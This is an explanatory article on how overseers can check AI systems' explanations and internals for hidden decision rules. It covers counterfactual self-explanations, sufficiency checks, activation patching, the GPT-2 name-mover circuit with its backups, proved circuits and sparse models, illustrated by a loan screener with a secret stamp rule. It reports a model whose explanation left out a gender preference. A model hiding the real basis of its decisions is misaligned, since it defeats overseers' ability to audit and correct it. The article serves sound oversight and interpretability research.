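Much of the help from explanations may come from information about the task rather than the particular model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result. A Llama model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers to reading questions by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. An overseer looking for a bad rule needs the information specific to the model, because a sensible explanation from another model would not mention the stamp.

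That second study also compared explanations that models wrote after answering with explanations that a program built by altering the text and measuring the effect. When the program named the most influential sentence, predictions improved by about 10 to 17 points, while the models' own justifications improved them by 3 to 4 points. When another model rewrote the program's findings as fluent prose, the gain fell to around 2 points.

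### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

An overseer can also ask the model what would have changed its decision. The answer should be valid, meaning that the model decides differently when given the altered input in a new conversation. To be useful as a contrastive explanation, the answer should also be minimal, meaning that it alters the input as little as possible while still changing the decision.

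Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models could seldom give a counterfactual that both reversed their decision and changed the input as little as possible. They used three simple tasks with two to four features, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn over $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, and the researchers ran seven models on all of them, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision. They then asked the models for a counterfactual, either with no conditions or with instructions to make the smallest possible change.

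| Request | Valid answers in the income task | Answers that gave a smallest change, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest change | 36.3% | 14.9% |

Without the instruction, models changed the input far too much. When asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That answer is correct but gives almost no information about where the model's valuation crosses the threshold. With the instruction, models usually changed the input too little to alter the decision.

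Random answers don't fully explain the errors, since 91.4% of one model's invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor arithmetic doesn't always explain them either, since o3 was perfect at picking the nearest of four inputs. The researchers read 30 samples of another model's reasoning and found no attempts to predict its own behaviour. The model reasoned as if some outside system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

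Those models are now old, but there is little newer evidence on whether models can find the smallest edit that changes a verdict. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit texts so that the models' own verdicts would change. Model size made a large difference. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded about 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The study measured how much of the original text the models kept, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so it doesn't show that large models can find minimal changes.

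The researchers also had the model list the words behind its verdict before editing them. The edits were then usually smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as relevant. But compared with the basic request, edits succeeded more often in only 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and less often in the other nine. Overlap with human judgment can mislead an overseer about the quality of an explanation. A model that based its decision on the branch stamp would score badly on that measure for correctly editing the stamp, and well for editing the income instead.

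An overseer can still use a valid counterfactual that changes too much, because a program can undo the unnecessary changes until only a minimal set is left. If the language model had correctly said that it would refuse File 1 with a poor income, a bad record and no stamp, the missing stamp would stay on the trimmed list of changes.

Training may improve self-prediction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to state how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that such reports can reflect changes in a model's behaviour during training. They trained models on reports about the models' original behaviour while holding that behaviour roughly steady. In cases where the behaviour changed anyway, the reports matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of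 the time, depending on the task.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to judge a wider range of edits, and the models improved on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained models' behavior but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

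### The cheaper check and its blind spots

A contrastive explanation is easier to check than a sufficient reason. If the language model writes that it would have refused a file had the record not been clean, the overseer can change the record and run the file again, perhaps three times in case the answers vary. If the model refuses every time, that confirms the claim.

The claim that a good income and a clean record were enough for approval covers every file with those two facts, so a single refusal would disprove it. No practical number of approvals can prove it, but 59 random variations without a refusal would give 95% confidence that at least 95% of such variations would be approved, which is the precision usually required of anchors. The test could still miss a rare exception. The sufficiency score of Pawar and colleagues needs only three runs per feature, about a twentieth as many, because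 it masks everything else at once, but this also makes it weaker evidence.

Both checks need a control. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so the overseer should also try a rewording that keeps the meaning. Otherwise, the overseer could mistake a reversal caused by the wording for evidence about the record. They also note that models sometimes keep giving the same answer without any of the relevant evidence. So to show that income and record are enough, the overseer should confirm that the model doesn't approve the file when those facts are also missing.

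Even with controls, confirming that the record made the difference doesn't show whether a stamp would also have changed the decision. The model might also have reached the same decision without that income and record, even if a check confirms that they were enough.

More importantly, both checks start from what the model mentioned. The researchers found GPT-5.2's preference only because they varied gender, which its explanation left out. An overseer should therefore vary forbidden features whether or not the model mentions them, and another model can suggest features that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues had one model look for unexpected behaviour in another model's answers and then run 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, for roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating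 model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that Gemma had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

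## Tests of sufficiency and difference on a model's internal parts

The tests described so far change a system's input and observe its output. Researchers can also change what happens inside the system. They record how strongly each part of a neural network responds to an input, overwrite some of those responses, and see whether the output changes. They often do this to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that carries out a particular task. As with input features, they can test whether these parts are enough to produce the behaviour and whether altering them changes it.

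Suppose the loan screener is a network with three parts. A merit detector is active if the income is adequate and the record is clean, and a stamp detector is active if the file has a stamp. An approver approves the file if either detector is active. An overseer who looked inside would see only numbers, without these names.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching copies the activity of one part of a network from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity of one part. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that part's activity with the saved activity, and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris".

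The prompt that produces the behaviour of interest is the clean one, and the other is the corrupted one. Copying a part's clean activity into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying its corrupted activity into a clean run (noising) tests whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

For the screener, the clean run uses File 1, which has an adequate income, a clean record and a stamp. The corrupted run uses a file that has none of these and that the screener refuses.

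| Part overwritten | Clean activity in the refused run | Corrupted activity in the approved run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merit detector | approve | still approve |
| Stamp detector | approve | still approve |
| Both detectors | approve | refuse |
| Approver | approve | refuse |

If the approver needs only one of the two detectors to be active, an overseer who corrupts one detector at a time would conclude that neither matters, but restoring them one at a time would reveal both. If the approver needs both detectors to be active, only corrupting would reveal them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn that corrupting and restoring are not symmetric.

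Restoring a part shows only that it was enough to recover the output in one corrupted run. The part's restored activity also includes the results of earlier parts. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by copying "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron is enough to get "Prize", but only because its saved activity already reflects the copying. Similarly, restoring the approver always gets a file approved, but this doesn't show the overseer why it was approved.

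### The corrupted prompt as the foil

Patching can only find parts that respond to the difference between the original and corrupted prompts, so the corrupted prompt serves as the foil. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark. If the prompt is translated into Italian instead, patching finds the parts that store its language and may miss the ones that recall the fact.

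The choice matters just as much for the screener. An overseer might take an approved file with a good income, a clean record and no stamp, and compare it with a copy that has a bad record. The stamp detector is inactive in both runs, so patching finds only the merit detector and the approver. Comparing two files with bad records, only one of them stamped, would find the stamp detector, but an overseer has little reason to choose that pair unless they already suspect the stamp.

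Patching can miss parts of a model's mechanism even when it is run on many pairs of prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model has to remember whether a variable in a computer program holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs but is the same in both prompts of a pair. Patching therefore misses the parts that copy the name, even though the model can't do the task without them.

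Some models come with ready-made pairs of inputs. Reward models score possible answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the answer people preferred as the clean input and the one they rejected as the corrupted input. This saves the overseer from inventing a foil, but the two answers may differ in many ways at once, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting a prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

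### Twenty-six heads and their backups

The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scores the correct name, here "Mary", above the other name more than 99% of the time.

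The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 of these heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the "name movers" away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

The researchers knocked out a head by replacing its activity with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. They measured performance by F, the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. F was 3.56 for the whole model. They ran three tests, described here with M for the model and C for the circuit.

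| Test | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Does C perform like M when everything outside C is knocked out? | C achieved 87% of M's score |
| Completeness | Do C and M still perform alike after losing the same set of heads, K? | Usually, but the worst sets found gave a difference of 3.09 |
| Minimality | Does each part of C matter once some others are gone? | Yes, by at least 1% of M's score |

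Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency. The researchers included the completeness test because knocking out all three name movers at once lowered the model's score by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, but other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight of these heads with the most effect backup name movers.

This is overdetermination in a real network, since either group of heads can produce the right name. Philosophers might call part of it pre-emption, because some of the backups produce the right name only when the name movers fail. Before the knockout, four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names or favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

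Knocking out only the name movers would suggest that they barely matter, although they normally do most of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda note that other parts usually compensate only partially for the loss. In another study they cite, compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A part can have a real effect without changing the final answer, so an overseer should measure how far the score moves.

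The backups are also easy to leave out of a circuit that passes the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without them, and its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's. The completeness test exposed the omission. For a set of heads K, it measures

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If K is the name movers, removing it stops the simpler circuit from doing the task but not the whole model, so the difference is large. Even the full 26-head circuit failed when a search program chose K to make the difference as large as possible, so the researchers had not found every relevant part.

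Their minimality test is less strict than the one for sufficient reasons. It allows a circuit to contain two complete routes, because each part of one route matters once the other is removed. If the tests gave exact yes-or-no answers and adding parts never made a sufficient circuit insufficient, a part would pass exactly when it belonged to at least one minimal sufficient circuit. This helps an overseer, who wants to see every route.

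### Why searches keep only one route

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation that interpretability researchers tend to assume, which is David Lewis's counterfactual account. On this account, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Tests based on this idea systematically miss causes that have a substitute.

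They can also miss intermediate steps. In an example that Mueller borrows, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, one part of a network can affect a later part without the final output depending on the earlier one. Mueller proposes making the later part the target of the search. In a small language model, one feature helped to continue number sequences, but a circuit found previously didn't show what activated it. A new search aimed at that feature found others that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. An overseer who found a suspicious part could run the same kind of search to learn what it responds to.

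Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out which connections each kind of test can find. Only corrupting finds every connection to a part that needs all its inputs, while only restoring finds them all when any one input is enough. In the second case, the smallest faithful circuit keeps just one of the connections. Most search methods rely on corrupting, which suggests that many published circuits leave out alternative connections.

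The researchers propose running both searches and comparing the results. A connection found only by restoring probably belongs to a set of alternatives. In their experiments, such sets typically linked backup paths for the same function. These connections would be a good place for an overseer to look for a stamp detector.

### Circuits with a proof

Most circuits have passed tests only on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input within a small distance of the original inputs. Their program deletes parts one at a time and keeps each deletion only if the proof still succeeds. They compared it with the same procedure using sampled inputs, on image networks with 8 to 72 parts. Each part was a neuron in the digit network and, in the others, a filter,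 which detects a pattern across an image.

| Task | Parts in network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Parts in proved circuit | Time to find a proved circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
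| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all held, as their proofs guaranteed, and were only slightly larger. But a guarantee over a wider range of changes can require almost the whole network. When each pixel of a digit could change five times as much, the average proved circuit grew to 29 of the 31 neurons.

Hadad and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers many foils at once. The circuit must still work when the other parts are given the activity they would have on any input in a range. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages met this standard, depending on the task and method. The guarantee would be especially useful for a refused loan file. If the range included stamped files, a circuit without the stamp detector would fail, because an active stamp detector would turn the refusal into an approval.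 The circuit must therefore include the stamp detector, just as every sufficient reason for a refusal includes the missing stamp.

The hitting-set relation between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations has a counterpart for circuits. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal leaves no working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest circuit is a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets, and vice versa. When the screener approves File 1, there are two minimal circuits, each consisting of the approver and one detector. The minimal blocking sets are the approver alone and the two detectors together. A search for the smallest circuit may return the one without the stamp detector. A search for the smallest blocking set returns only the approver and misses the pair of detectors, which shows both routes.

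The relation requires that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. This requirement always holds for fixing more input features, but it can fail for circuits. Suppose three parts each output the number x, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. Removing any one part gives 0 or 2x, so all three seem essential, but the third alone gives the right answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that the requirement holds under three conditions: the circuit has both of their guarantees, the range for the other parts includes the range of inputs, and any mixture of activity from different inputs counts as possible.

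*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees instead that the circuit stays the same if someone changes a limited number of the examples used to find it. This protects against chance quirks in the sample. But if the bank's sample contained fewer stamped files than that limit, the certified circuit would be the same without them, so a rule that shows up only in those files could go unnoticed.

### Sparse models that pass both tests

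Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made circuits easier to find by training small language models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform well with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

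The researchers then froze each circuit instead and left the rest of the model running. Performance collapsed, so they describe the circuits as both sufficient and necessary. This result rules out a completely separate backup route that performs well on the same tasks.

Passing both tests doesn't rule out a second route that shares a part with the first. For example, the circuit made up of the merit detector and the approver approves File 1 with the stamp detector switched off, so it is sufficient. Removing the circuit stops the approval, because no file can be approved without the approver. The circuit passes both tests but leaves out the second route, which runs from the stamp detector to the approver.

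The completeness test would reveal this. If the overseer removes only the merit detector from both the circuit and the whole screener, the circuit refuses File 1 but the screener still approves it, so there must be another route to approval outside the circuit. Like giving the applicant a bad record, this test doesn't require anyone to suspect the stamp, but it works only on stamped files.

### Finding a bad rule from its circuit

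Circuits have revealed rules that work on ordinary inputs but fail on others. Gao and colleagues studied, among other tasks, how a model closes a list in Python, which takes one bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A correct rule would instead track which brackets are still open.

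The researchers could therefore predict two kinds of mistake. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average so that the model uses only one. Both predictions were correct, and the second also held for ordinary models of similar ability. Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict mistakes. GPT-2 small relies on which name is repeated, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of adding this sentence without the circuit.

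These are the most encouraging results for an overseer, since the researchers found the flaw by reading the rule, with no list of forbidden features. But people had to do the reading, and they already knew the right rule. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and these were among the simplest-looking ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models, which may make the reading easier to automate.

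Scale is the bigger obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect to train a frontier model this way. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type. Gao and colleagues suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviours such as deception. A bank whose screener does only one job might be able to train a sparse model from the start.
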